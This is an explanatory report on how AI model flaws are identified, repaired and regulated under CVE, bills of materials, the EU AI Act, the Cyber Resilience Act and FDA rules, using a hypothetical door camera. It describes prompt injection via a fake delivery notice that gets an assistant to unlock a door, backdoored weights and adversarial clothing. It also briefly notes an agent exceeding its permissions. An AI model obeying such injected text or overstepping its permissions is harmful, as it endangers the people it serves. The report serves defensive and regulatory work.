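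Scoring a flaw's severity is harder because the formula has no term for the attack success rate. An injection that makes the door camera's assistant reveal the household's stored messages can score 7.5 whether it works every time or once in 100 attempts. A scorer could set the complexity to high, which lowers the score to 5.9, but complexity has only two settings.

It's unclear what an identifier for adversarial examples should cover. Giving each example its own identifier would be useless, because an attacker can calculate any number of jacket patterns. A single identifier could cover the whole problem, and Spring and colleagues cite a precedent: the weakness in MD5, an old hash algorithm, received just one. But developers could replace MD5 with a better algorithm, whereas an identifier for adversarial examples would apply to every product with an image classifier, and no patch would remove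 it.

A vulnerability record could identify a backdoored weights file by its hash, but fine-tuning changes the hash, so a scanner that looks for the original would miss every fine-tuned copy. Microsoft (2023) counts a backdoor as a vulnerability if someone can show that it persists in the final model and that specific inputs trigger it, and rates its severity by how the product uses the model. For example, the same backdoored detector would be more serious in a door camera than in an app that sorts holiday photographs.

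### What counts as a vulnerability

Every detector misses some people, so a missed visitor is not necessarily a security flaw. Spring and colleagues use CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. Missing a visitor in thick fog is a performance problem, but if a burglar can avoid detection by wearing stripes, the detector has a vulnerability. The company could make its policy testable by setting a limit, such as missing at most 2% of visitors in any kind of clothing. A 60% miss rate for striped jackets would then violate the policy, but a single miss would not.

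NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* would give a model an identifier only if the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and the problem is specific enough to that model for an identifier to help users repair it. NVIDIA says models almost never meet either condition. It argues that all models are susceptible to adversarial examples, and that the application should limit access and detect malicious queries. If a model file runs malicious code, the fault lies with the software that loads it. NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately planted backdoors, because the poisoned weights are a distinct file that people can track.

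NVIDIA compares the model to a database that works as designed even when a carelessly written application exposes it to malicious queries. A programmer can fully fix that application with parameterised queries, but David C pointed out that language models have no equivalent fix. The stripes also seem to pass NVIDIA's second test if one version of the detector misses them and the next does not. NVIDIA publishes its own models, so it has an interest in the answer.

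The CVE programme seems to lean the same way. Minutes of the CVE Board describe a draft playbook on when to assign identifiers to flaws in AI products. The playbook focuses on prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files, and the working group that wrote it emphasised that most problems arise in applications, not in the models. The programme may also have little capacity for new kinds of report. At its forum in July 2026, it heard that the growing number of bugs found with AI was increasing the workload from triage to assigning identifiers (CVE Program, 2026).

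Many of the organisations that assign identifiers to flaws are software makers, and they have considerable discretion over which flaws receive one. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations from its policy. It generally assigns identifiers to flaws in software it distributes but not to flaws on its own servers. Microsoft, by contrast, assigned one to EchoLeak, a flaw it repaired on its servers.

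MITRE's other catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists types of mistake instead of individual flaws. In April 2026, MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* included 17 of CWE's 944 weaknesses. Thirteen were general, such as missing authorisation. The four specific to AI were poor handling of adversarial inputs, failure to check a generative model's output, prompt injection, and unsuitable settings for generating output. None of the 17 was specifically about poisoned training data or backdoored weights.

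MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced version 5.0 of the list in October, with support for describing the phases of AI development. The accompanying change log records no important change to the AI-specific group. Someone reporting a backdoor might use the general entry "Hidden Functionality", but a developer could not tell from it whether to look in the code or the training data.

### Repairs and their side effects

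Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which only reduces the harm. When the flaw is in a model's weights, there is no faulty code to remove, so companies often start with a mitigation.

The quickest repair is usually a filter or rule outside the model. The camera company could send an alert whenever a motion sensor detects movement but the detector reports nobody. This would leave the detector unchanged, but residents would get false alarms from cats and branches. Anyone who can get around the rule can also still exploit the flaw. Microsoft's repairs after EchoLeak blocked particular ways of sending data out of Copilot, and researchers later found other ways.

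If a recent update introduced the fault, the company can roll back to the previous model, whose behaviour it already knows. That model still has any faults the update repaired. If a camera rejects older versions to stop burglars from reinstalling them, it will also reject the previous model until the company signs it again under a higher version number. Rolling back doesn't remove a backdoor in the university group's original weights, because every version of the detector started from them.

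Fine-tuning on corrected examples, such as pictures of people in stripes labeled "person", changes the model itself and can disturb what the detector had already learned. Suppose the old detector gets 9,700 of 10,000 test pictures right. The new one corrects 250 of the 300 errors but makes 150 new ones. It now gets 9,800 right, so a report that gives only the accuracy shows an improvement from 97% to 98%. If most of the new errors are pictures of people in wheelchairs, the company has largely fixed one flaw but introduced another. It can discover this only by comparing the two versions' results on each picture.

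Fine-tuning may also leave part of the fault behind, as it did when Souly and colleagues tried to remove their backdoor from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Other methods try to remove a learned behaviour while keeping everything else, which researchers call machine unlearning. A simple version looks for weights that minimise

L_keep(w) − λ L_forget(w)

Here L_keep is the loss on examples the model should still handle well, and L_forget is the loss on examples of the unwanted behaviour. Training lowers L_keep and raises L_forget. If λ is too large, the model gets worse at its normal task, and if λ is too small, the behaviour persists. The company also needs examples of the behaviour, so it can't use this method on a backdoor whose trigger it doesn't know. Deleting parts of the model doesn't require such examples, but Hughes and colleagues found that it can make a backdoor more effective.

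Compressing a repaired model can undo the repair, because rounding may cancel small changes to the weights. The repair might then work on the company's computers but not on the camera, so the company has to test the compressed file.

Retraining from scratch is the most thorough repair, provided the company has found the poisoned data and does not start from the same downloaded weights. It is also the slowest and most expensive repair, and it can change the model's behaviour on all inputs. The backdoor may still return by accident, for example if an old build script downloads the university group's weights again during a routine update. The company should therefore keep pictures with the trigger in its tests permanently.

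### Bills of materials for AI

When someone discovers a backdoor in the university group's weights, a bill of materials can help other manufacturers find out which of their products contain those weights. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidance on what a bill of materials for AI should contain in addition to the usual list of software components. The guidance covers seven subjects: the bill of materials itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators.

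The door camera's bill of materials might include these entries:

| Field | Person detector | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model producer | The camera company and the university group | The outside provider |
| Model version | The company's own version number | The provider's version name, or "unknown" |
| Model hash | Hash of the weights file on the camera | "Unknown", because the company has no access to the file |
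| Lineage | The university group's model, then fine-tuning | Whatever the provider discloses |
| Dataset provenance | Web pictures, customers' clips, the contractor's labels | Mostly undisclosed |
| Data flow | From the lens to the alert | From household messages to the provider's servers, and back to the lock |
| Security metrics | Miss rate for patterned clothing | Success rate of prompt injections |

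The lineage entry would be the most useful after a backdoor is discovered, because fine-tuning has changed the model's hash but not its history. The entry is only as reliable as the company that wrote it. None of the fields would have revealed the backdoor beforehand, because the dataset entries can list a source without showing which of its pictures are poisoned, and the miss rate covers only the patterns the company tested.

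The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group states that a bill of materials is not enough by itself and must be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners. Those scanners depend on published records. If nobody assigns identifiers to flaws in weights, a scanner may have no record to compare with the detector's entry.

The group also considered a field for how much an AI system may decide on its own, but left it out. For the door camera, the field would have shown that the assistant can open the door, which a reader now has to infer from the data flow.

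CycloneDX and SPDX, the two common file formats for bills of materials, can both describe models. CycloneDX added model entries in version 1.5 in 2023, and SPDX added profiles for AI and datasets in version 3.0 in 2024. In July 2026, agencies from more than a dozen countries published CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which replaces a US list from 2021. The new list applies to all software, but ASD's ACSC (2026), Australia's cyber security centre, notes in its summary that AI systems and cloud services may need additional elements.

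*Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes how one small manufacturer prepared its security monitoring product for the Act. The product uses a language model on a local computer to choose responses to attacks. The team used one tool to generate a CycloneDX list of software packages and a scanner to check them against known vulnerabilities. It recorded the AI component separately, with its own support period and a model card (a short description of a model and its limits). Standard methods for listing threats did not cover unsafe actions by the model or manipulated prompts, so the team took these from a separate catalogue of AI controls. Most of the gaps it found were missing documents rather than missing protections. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer, so this is not an independent assessment.

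### When a provider changes the model

The provider of the door camera's assistant can replace the model's weights without asking the camera company. The new model may interpret the residents' wishes differently, or follow instructions in a fake delivery notice that the old one ignored. If the provider has a policy like OpenAI's, the camera company may never see a public identifier for a flaw that appeared or disappeared on the provider's servers.

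Many providers offer a general model name that points to the current version, and separate names for fixed versions. A company that requests a fixed version, which is called version pinning, can test a new version before switching to it. However, the provider may still change the filters or runtime around the pinned model, and the company has no hash to check the weights against. Providers also retire old versions, so pinning only postpones the change.

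Pinning a product to one model version can leave it less secure. For example, a company that stayed with Claude Opus 4.8 would have missed the much better resistance to prompt injection that Anthropic measured in Opus 5. Switching automatically to each new model is also risky, because newer models are not always more robust.

Before switching, the company can run regression tests, which check that what used to work still does. For the assistant, these would include genuine delivery notices, earlier attacks and ambiguous requests from residents. A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so one correct answer proves little. If the assistant wrongly unlocks the door in 1% of independent runs, the company needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

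The company should continue testing afterwards, because even a pinned service can change. Suppose it sends 50 test messages every night, and an unannounced change causes the assistant to fail on 2% of them. The company has a 64% chance of noticing on the first night and a 95% chance of noticing by the third. It can also monitor how often the assistant tries to unlock real doors. A sudden increase may mean that the model has changed, though it could also be seasonal, such as a rise in requests before Christmas.

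If the tests fail, the company needs a way to respond without waiting for the provider. The product that Koutidis and colleagues describe falls back to fixed rules when its model is unavailable. The camera company could similarly disable the assistant's unlock command from its own server and let residents open the door by phone until the provider repairs the model or the company finds another.

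## European Union law: the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

If the camera company sells its product in the European Union, the law requires much of the testing, record-keeping and repair described so far, mainly through two regulations from 2024. The AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to how much harm they could do. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security requirements for products with digital elements, which are hardware or software products together with their remote data processing.

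The AI Act names most of the model attacks explained earlier, but its security duty covers relatively few products. The CRA covers almost every product that connects to a device or a network, although medical devices and vehicles largely fall under separate rules. The CRA's list of security requirements does not mention AI.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which face the Act's strictest product duties, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle. Its fifth paragraph requires these systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities.

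The protective measures have to address, where appropriate, data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". The Act uses "model poisoning" to mean the manipulation of pre-trained components used in training, such as the weights from the university group. It does not define model flaws, so the term could include anything from a blind spot to a backdoor. Developers have to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve such attacks.

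Article 15 of the AI Act treats accidents and attacks separately. Its accuracy and robustness requirements apply when the person detector misses visitors in fog, and its cybersecurity requirements apply when a burglar wears stripes to avoid detection.

To meet the Act's resilience requirement, security measures only have to suit the circumstances and the risks. This is sensible because no known defence stops every attack. But the Act sets no maximum attack success rate. The instructions for use must state the level of cybersecurity for which the developers tested the system, and the Act does not specify how to measure that level. If 2% of attackers succeed against a company's assistant within 15 attempts, the company cannot tell from Article 15 whether that is good enough.

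### Whether the door camera is high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what it is used for.

The Act classes an AI system in a product as high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by the EU product laws listed in the Act, or be such a product itself, and those laws must require an outside body to assess the product. A camera with Wi-Fi falls under one of the listed laws, the Radio Equipment Directive. The detector and the assistant might count as safety components, because the Act's 2024 definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property. But makers of radio equipment can usually assess their own products if they follow the official standards, so the camera probably doesn't meet the second condition. The CRA is not one of the listed laws, so an outside assessment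 under the CRA would not make the camera's AI high-risk.

The Act also lists high-risk uses, including remote biometric identification. The detector does not identify anyone, because it reports only that somebody is at the door. If the company added a feature that matched visitors' faces to stored pictures and announced their names, that could count as remote biometric identification. Confirming a resident's claimed identity before unlocking the door would not, because the Act exempts biometric verification.

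The camera is therefore probably not high-risk, so Article 15 probably does not apply to it. This seems odd for a product that can let a stranger into a home, but the CRA fills most of the gap.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

Annex I of the CRA contains the essential cybersecurity requirements. Part I concerns the product itself. The manufacturer assesses the risks, then applies the relevant requirements. The table shows what some of them could mean for the camera's models.

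| Requirement in Part I | Possible measure for the door camera |
|---|---|
| No known exploitable vulnerabilities when sold | Repair the detector's blind spot for stripes before launch |
| Secure default settings | Keep the unlock command off until a resident enables it |
| Protection against unauthorised access | Require a login for recorded clips |
| Integrity of data, commands, programs and settings | Check the model file's signature at every start |
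| Limited attack surface | Restrict who can send the assistant messages |
| Reduced impact of incidents | Ask a resident to confirm before the door opens |
| Records of relevant activity | Log every tool call |

Under Part II, which covers vulnerability handling, the manufacturer must keep a bill of materials, fix vulnerabilities without delay, test the product regularly, accept reports from outsiders and distribute free security updates. It must normally do this for at least five years, or for a shorter period if the product is expected to be in use for less time.

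On 27 July 2026, the European Commission published guidance on the CRA, document C(2026) 5252, with 67 examples and diagrams. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says the authorities that supervise products are likely to consult it. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes the guidance as adopted, while cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* says formal adoption has to wait for all the language versions, though the wording is expected to be final. The Commission also updated its list of frequently asked questions on 2 July.

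The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is hard to apply to language models. The company knows that some message will probably get past the assistant's defences, so a literal reading would keep every such product off the market. According to Orrick, the guidance says that manufacturers cannot remove all risk but must reduce it to an appropriate level, and may have to change the product's design or purpose if other measures are not enough. A plausible reading is that general susceptibility to prompt injection is a risk to reduce, but if a specific message reliably opens the door, that is a known vulnerability to fix before sale.

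The company cannot leave its customers to deal with the problem. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK, gives the example of a manufacturer that tells customers to use a product only in trusted networks. Such a note does not replace authentication. By the same logic, a warning in the manual that strangers may deceive the assistant would not replace a confirmation on the resident's phone.

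Orrick reports that regular testing also requires manufacturers to review whether new threats call for new tests. A company that ran the same list of prompt injections every month would probably not meet this requirement. The results of adaptive attacks show that a fixed list can miss weaknesses.

The camera must undergo a stricter assessment than most connected products. According to Recital 10 of the European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (CRA, 2024), smart home products with security functions, such as door locks and alarm systems, carry a higher risk. The CRA classifies them as important products, and manufacturers may assess them without an outside body only if they apply suitable official standards or an accepted certification scheme.

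A manufacturer may be able to self-assess a home security product that includes a language assistant, even if the standard for such products does not cover the assistant. Classification depends on a product's core functionality, and Orrick reports that a manufacturer may assess the whole product itself if it applies the standard to that functionality and takes additional measures against other risks. The camera company could then certify a risky assistant without an outside body examining it.

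### How one assessment can count for both Acts

Suppose the company adds the face recognition feature and the camera becomes high-risk. Article 12 of the CRA, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024), is meant to spare the company from proving its cybersecurity twice. The camera counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if three conditions are met:

- The camera fulfils Part I of Annex I.
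- The company's processes fulfil Part II.
- The declaration of conformity under the CRA demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

This saves the company less work than it first appears to, because the third condition still requires it to consider the requirements of Article 15. According to Recital 51, the CRA risk assessment should cover attempts to alter an AI system's behaviour, including data poisoning and adversarial attacks. A high-risk product's risk assessment therefore has to take these attacks into account, even though Annex I does not list them. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not create duties by themselves.

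The AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements are separate from the CRA's security requirements. A face recognition system that is secure enough to meet the CRA could still breach the AI Act if it often confuses two neighbours.

The assessment normally follows the AI Act's procedure. But if the AI Act would let developers of an important product assess it themselves, the CRA's stricter procedure applies to the cybersecurity requirements. Without this exception, adding AI to a smart lock could have made its security assessment easier.

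### Whether Article 15 fits AI agents

The list in Article 15 fits classifiers better than agents, and it does not include prompt injection. When the assistant follows an instruction in a fake delivery notice, nobody has poisoned its training data or altered its weights. It is also debatable whether the notice is an adversarial example, which must cause the model to make a mistake, since developers train models to follow instructions. A false note planted in the assistant's memory changes stored data, not the training data that the list mentions. The damage occurs because the product, not the model, gives the assistant control of the lock.

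The wording around the list answers much of this objection. The general duty covers any attempt by an unauthorised third party to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and a message that makes the assistant unlock the door is clearly such an attempt. The Act also says that measures "shall include" those on the list, which does not exclude others. A court would probably find that Article 15 covers prompt injection.

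That reply does not help when no third party has manipulated the agent, such as when it exceeds its permissions while carrying out a resident's request. The Act's separate rules on risk management and human oversight have to cover these cases. The open wording also gives developers little practical help. It requires them to resist an injection but does not specify that limiting the agent's access is more reliable than filtering its messages. Annex I of the CRA is more useful because its requirements to limit the attack surface and reduce the impact of incidents apply directly to what an agent may do.

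### Which parts of the camera the manufacturer answers for

Under the CRA, the company that sells the camera under its own name is the manufacturer, whether or not it trained the models itself. Its exact duties depend on who developed each part.

The university group produced the downloaded weights, so the company has to exercise due diligence by checking that it can use them without compromising the camera. Orrick explains that someone who integrates an open-source component does not become responsible for that component's own compliance, but the finished product still has to comply. If the weights contain a backdoor, the company therefore has to deal with it in the camera, even though it did not plant it. *AI in every product the 24 hour reporting duty included*, from the law firm CMS, somewhat overstates manufacturers' responsibility by saying they are liable for third-party components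 as for their own software.

The company's own fine-tuning is ordinary product development. The essential requirements apply to the resulting detector directly.

The assistant is more complicated because it runs on someone else's servers. Remote processing counts as part of the product if the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and if the manufacturer developed the software or had it developed under its responsibility. SCHUTZWERK confirms that the final guidance uses this test. It does not matter who operates the servers.

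The provider's language model does not meet the last condition, because the provider developed it for many customers. The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) explains that "under its responsibility" refers to software built solely for the manufacturer and to its specifications. Licensing a slightly modified version of an existing service is not enough. So if the company fine-tunes the provider's model through the provider's website, the result would probably still be an outside service.

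The company must still treat this service much like a component. The draft compares it with a customer support chat in a banking app that an outside firm developed and runs. The bank must exercise due diligence and protect its app, for example by separating the chat from the main banking functions. For the camera, that suggests separating the assistant from the lock.

The camera company also runs the server program that connects the household's messages, the provider's model and the lock. Because the company wrote this program and the camera cannot offer its assistant without it, the program is remote data processing and must meet the essential requirements.

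| Part | Classification under the CRA | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and firmware | Product | Meet Annex I |
| University group's weights | Third-party component, if weights count as software | Due diligence |
| Fine-tuned detector | The company's own development | Meet Annex I |
| Company's server program | Remote data processing | Meet Annex I |
| Provider's language model | Outside service, similar to a component | Due diligence and protective measures in the product |

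This boundary largely follows what industry had requested. DIGITALEUROPE argued in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing solutions under the CRA* (July 2025) that the CRA should cover cloud services only if they qualify as remote data processing integrated into a product. Under this boundary, the product includes the simpler program that passes on the model's output, but not the provider's model itself, whose output determines whether the door opens.

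### Code that an AI tool wrote

The CRA makes no exception for AI-generated code. In the March draft, the European Commission states that a manufacturer must implement the essential requirements directly in any function it develops itself. If a coding assistant leaves out the access check for recorded clips, the manufacturer is as responsible as if an employee had left it out.

A package recommended by the coding assistant becomes part of the camera if a developer installs it in the firmware, but the assistant does not. The company then has to exercise due diligence and list the package in its bill of materials. The AI Act's security duty does not apply to the firmware, because Article 15 covers AI systems, not ordinary programs written with their help.

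### Article 55 and the provider's model

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The strictest apply to models with systemic risk, meaning that they could cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. For a typical language model with N weights that is trained on D tokens, developers estimate the number as

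C ≈ 6 × N × D

The largest model in the 250-document study had 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens, which works out to about 2 × 10²² calculations. That is roughly 1/500 of the limit, but leading commercial models can exceed it.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to test the models against attacks, reduce the systemic risks and report serious incidents. Providers must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. These duties have applied since August 2025.

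This would help the camera company if an intruder tried to replace the weights on the provider's servers, but it does much less against a fake delivery notice. The recital behind Article 55 emphasises stolen or leaked models, unauthorised releases and ways around safety measures. A provider could protect its weights well and still offer a model that sometimes obeys instructions in a courier's message. Article 55 also does not apply to smaller models, so the camera company has to examine the model it uses.

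### Whether weights are software

Under the CRA, only something that "consists of computer code" counts as software. In its March draft guidance, the European Commission explains that computer code can generally mean machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code written in a programming language. Model weights are neither machine code nor source code. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the final guidance still describes software as machine code and source code.

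How the weights are classified makes little difference for the finished camera, because the camera is a product either way and Annex I of the CRA protects the integrity of data as well as programs. The CRA defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition includes a detector's blind spot even if none of the code is faulty.

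Whether weights count as software or only as data matters more when a firm supplies them separately. The CRA defines a component as software or hardware. If weights are only data, a file of weights may not be a product under the CRA, and the due diligence duty for components may not literally cover it. The bill of materials might also omit the file. A manufacturer would still have to consider the weights in its risk assessment, but it would get less help from the supplier.

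Weights arguably work like code because they determine what the runtime does. This argument is stronger for a file that includes a computation graph than for a safetensors file, which contains no operations. But it would be strange to classify the same detector as software in one format and data in another. A sensible authority would probably look at the model and its runtime together. CMS assumes that the CRA's duties for components apply to AI models. Until the Commission or a court decides, a manufacturer would be wise to treat weights as a component.

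The uncertainty also affects repairs. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to the component's maintainer and share any software modification that fixes it. If the camera company removes a backdoor by retraining the model, it is unclear whether it must give the university group the new weights, which may contain what the model learned from customers' clips. Either way, it could describe the trigger to the group.

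### When an update makes a new product

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a change to a product already on the market is a substantial modification if it affects compliance with Part I of Annex I or alters the product's intended purpose. The modified product then counts as new, and the manufacturer has to assess it again. If another company makes the change, it can have the same duties.

Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance* explains that someone who assembles components into a new product is the manufacturer of that product and is not modifying an old one, even if they adapted the components. The camera company's fine-tuning before the first sale is therefore not a modification. CMS calls fine-tuning a strong indicator of a substantial modification, which may be right when a company changes the purpose of somebody else's finished product but is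 too broad as a general rule.

An update to cameras already in people's homes is judged by its effect. SCHUTZWERK notes that neither the version number nor the amount of changed code is decisive. The manufacturer has to ask whether the update creates new ways to attack the product, or makes known attacks more likely or more harmful, and whether its earlier risk assessment already covered these risks.

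| Update | Probable classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining that removes the blind spot for stripes | Not substantial | It lowers the risk and keeps the purpose |
| Retraining that also creates a serious new blind spot | Possibly substantial | It adds a risk that the company had not assessed |
| Letting an assistant that only read messages unlock the door | Substantial, unless already assessed | The assistant can now control access to the home |
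| Moving the detector from the camera to a server | Probably substantial | It changes where the pictures go and what the camera depends on |
| A new model version installed by the assistant's provider | Not substantial, according to the March draft | The provider's service is not the manufacturer's responsibility |

The draft supports the third row with the example of a dashboard that at first only displays machine data and later gains the ability to control the machines. The European Commission also describes a messaging app whose original risk assessment covered group chats, so adding them later is not a substantial modification. The camera company could likewise plan for retraining from the start and specify the tests each new detector has to pass.

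Even good tests may miss a blind spot that the retraining created, so the company could in good faith wrongly classify an update as harmless.

Under the last row of the table, a new version of the provider's model triggers no new conformity assessment, although it may change the assistant more than anything the camera company does. The draft guidance encourages manufacturers to have providers tell them about changes, and manufacturers may need to revise their risk assessments. Addleshaw Goddard does not list this passage among those that the final guidance changed. If the camera company switched to another provider, it would have to examine the new dependency and data flows, as it would for any other update.

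The AI Act regime applies a numerical threshold to modifications, while the CRA relies on case-by-case judgment. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, a company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Fine-tuning on a few thousand delivery notices takes far less than that but could still change how the assistant responds to a burglar, so the threshold is a poor guide to whether a modification affects security.

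### Reporting within 24 hours

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents that affect the products' security. The reports go through a single online platform to a national computer security team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Deadline | Report |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware | Early warning |
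| 72 hours after becoming aware | Fuller notification |
| 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | Final report on an exploited vulnerability |
| One month after the fuller notification | Final report on a severe incident |

A mitigation is enough to start the 14-day period for the final report. This suits models, because the company may be able to disable the unlock command within hours but need months to get a better model. The final report may then come long before the repair.

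The manufacturer counts as aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. If a researcher publishes a message that makes the assistant unlock the door, the company has a vulnerability to repair but does not yet have to report it. According to Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, as cited by SCHUTZWERK, a published attack method does not count as active exploitation unless somebody has been observed using it. If a burglar uses the message and the company's logs show it followed by the unlock command, the 24-hour reporting period begins once the company has established this.

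It is harder to establish that somebody exploited a detector. Suppose a burglar in a striped jacket walks past the camera without triggering an alert. This could be a deliberate attack or an ordinary error. The company could digitally remove the stripes from the recording and run it through the detector again. If the detector then finds the burglar, the stripes caused the miss, but the burglar may not have chosen the jacket for that reason. The company should record when it reached its conclusion, because cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) reports that when the platform opened, it did not record the moment of awareness.

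Addleshaw Goddard explains that a manufacturer has to report a flaw in a third-party component only if somebody exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. The camera company would not have to report an attack on another product that uses the same language model, but it would still have to check whether its camera has the same weakness.

The reporting duty covers cameras sold before the CRA fully applies, and it continues after the support period ends. It does not cover exploitation the manufacturer knew about before 11 September 2026.

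noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives the maximum fine for breaching the essential requirements. For a company with a worldwide annual turnover of T, it is

max(€15 million, 0.025 × T)

The percentage-based fine exceeds €15 million once turnover is above €600 million. Breaching the reporting duty can lead to a fine of the same size, but small companies cannot be fined merely for missing the 24-hour deadline.

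### Later deadlines and missing standards

Most of the CRA's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. A camera sold before that date must meet them only if the company substantially modifies it afterwards. Even then, Orrick reports, the company does not have to make the whole product comply. Cameras with old detectors could therefore remain in use for years without meeting Annex I.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will also come later than planned. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Omnibus, moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the listed product laws. If the company added face recognition, it would have to comply with Article 15 from 2 December 2027 and with the rest of the CRA from 11 December 2027.

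The missing standards were a main reason for the delay. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard (a European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal), its product is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. As of 27 July 2026, the CRA had no such standard, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. The Commission has requested about 41. The two central ones, on secure development and vulnerability handling, were due by 31 October 2026, those for particular types of product by 31 December 2026, and the rest by 30 October 2027.

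If the standard for home security products is not ready in time, the company will probably need an outside body to assess the camera, and many other manufacturers may want an appointment at the same time.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on a separate cybersecurity standard for AI systems to support Article 15. A third body, ETSI, has already published baseline security requirements for AI as EN 304 223. Manufacturers can use these requirements as a checklist, but they were not developed as a harmonised standard for the AI Act and do not by themselves provide a presumption of conformity. Writing a useful standard is difficult because developers still disagree about how to measure resistance to attack. A required score on a fixed list of attacks would be easy to check, but attackers who adapt their methods could make the score meaningless.

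### Liability to the people harmed

The CRA and the AI Act mainly give authorities powers over companies. Victims can seek compensation under the new Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by a defective product, even if they were not careless. Each member state has to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products first sold after 9 December 2026.

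The directive expressly treats software as a product, and its recitals include AI systems. The European Commission notes in a footnote to its March draft that mere source code is not a product under the directive, but a camera with working models certainly is. Unlike the CRA, the directive also counts a digital service as a component if the product needs the service for one of its functions and the manufacturer has agreed to its integration. The assistant's remote model would probably qualify, so the camera company could be liable for a defect in it.

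If the assistant lets in a burglar who injures a resident, the resident has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them. A court can presume a defect if the camera breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, which may include those of the CRA. It can also relax the burden of proof when technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, and a resident would struggle to explain a model's weights. The company cannot reduce its liability just because the burglar contributed to the harm. The directive may not cover stolen jewellery, since it refers to property that is damaged or destroyed.

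The company may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This defence would be weak for prompt injection, which researchers have documented for years. It would be much stronger for the kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed, which no efficient test can find. The directive lets member states exclude the defence under certain conditions, so the outcome could depend on the country.

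## Rules for medical devices and vehicles, and rules outside the EU

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) excludes medical devices and motor vehicles because the EU already regulates their safety and security under separate laws. The exclusion depends on the product rather than the buyer, so the door camera still falls under the CRA when a hospital installs it, while the program that marks suspicious tissue in the hospital's scans falls under medical device law. Legislators wrote most of these older rules for ordinary software, so training data and model weights rarely appear in them.

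### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise most AI-enabled medical devices before companies can sell them. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports about 1,450 authorised so far, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. A hypothetical example of such a device is a scan reader, a program that marks possible tumours in CT scans.

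The binding security duties are in section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022. They apply to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker could exploit. Manufacturers must have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale. They must also provide a software bill of materials, which helps show where components came from, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The duties don't mention models, but they cover software that reads medical scans with a poisoned model as well as software with a missing access check.

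The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains how to meet the duties. This final version came out in February and replaced one from June 2025. The FDA's advice on AI models is in a separate document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which is only a draft. Both documents contain recommendations.

The draft names seven AI risks that an attacker could cause or worsen. Four are data poisoning, evasion, data leakage, and copying a model or details from its training data. The other three are overfitting, bias and performance drift, which engineers usually treat as faults. The FDA points out that an attacker can cause them, for example by slowly shifting the data a device receives. The draft mentions backdoors under bias, where a manufacturer might not look for them. Prompt injection is not on the list, perhaps because the FDA does not appear to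 have authorised any device with generative AI.

### The evidence the FDA asks for

The scan reader's manufacturer would add the AI risks to its threat model and security risk assessment. Its testing would include at least penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, and fuzz testing, which feeds a program malformed inputs. The manufacturer would explain why its tests suit those risks, and describe how it controls access to data and prevents leaks.

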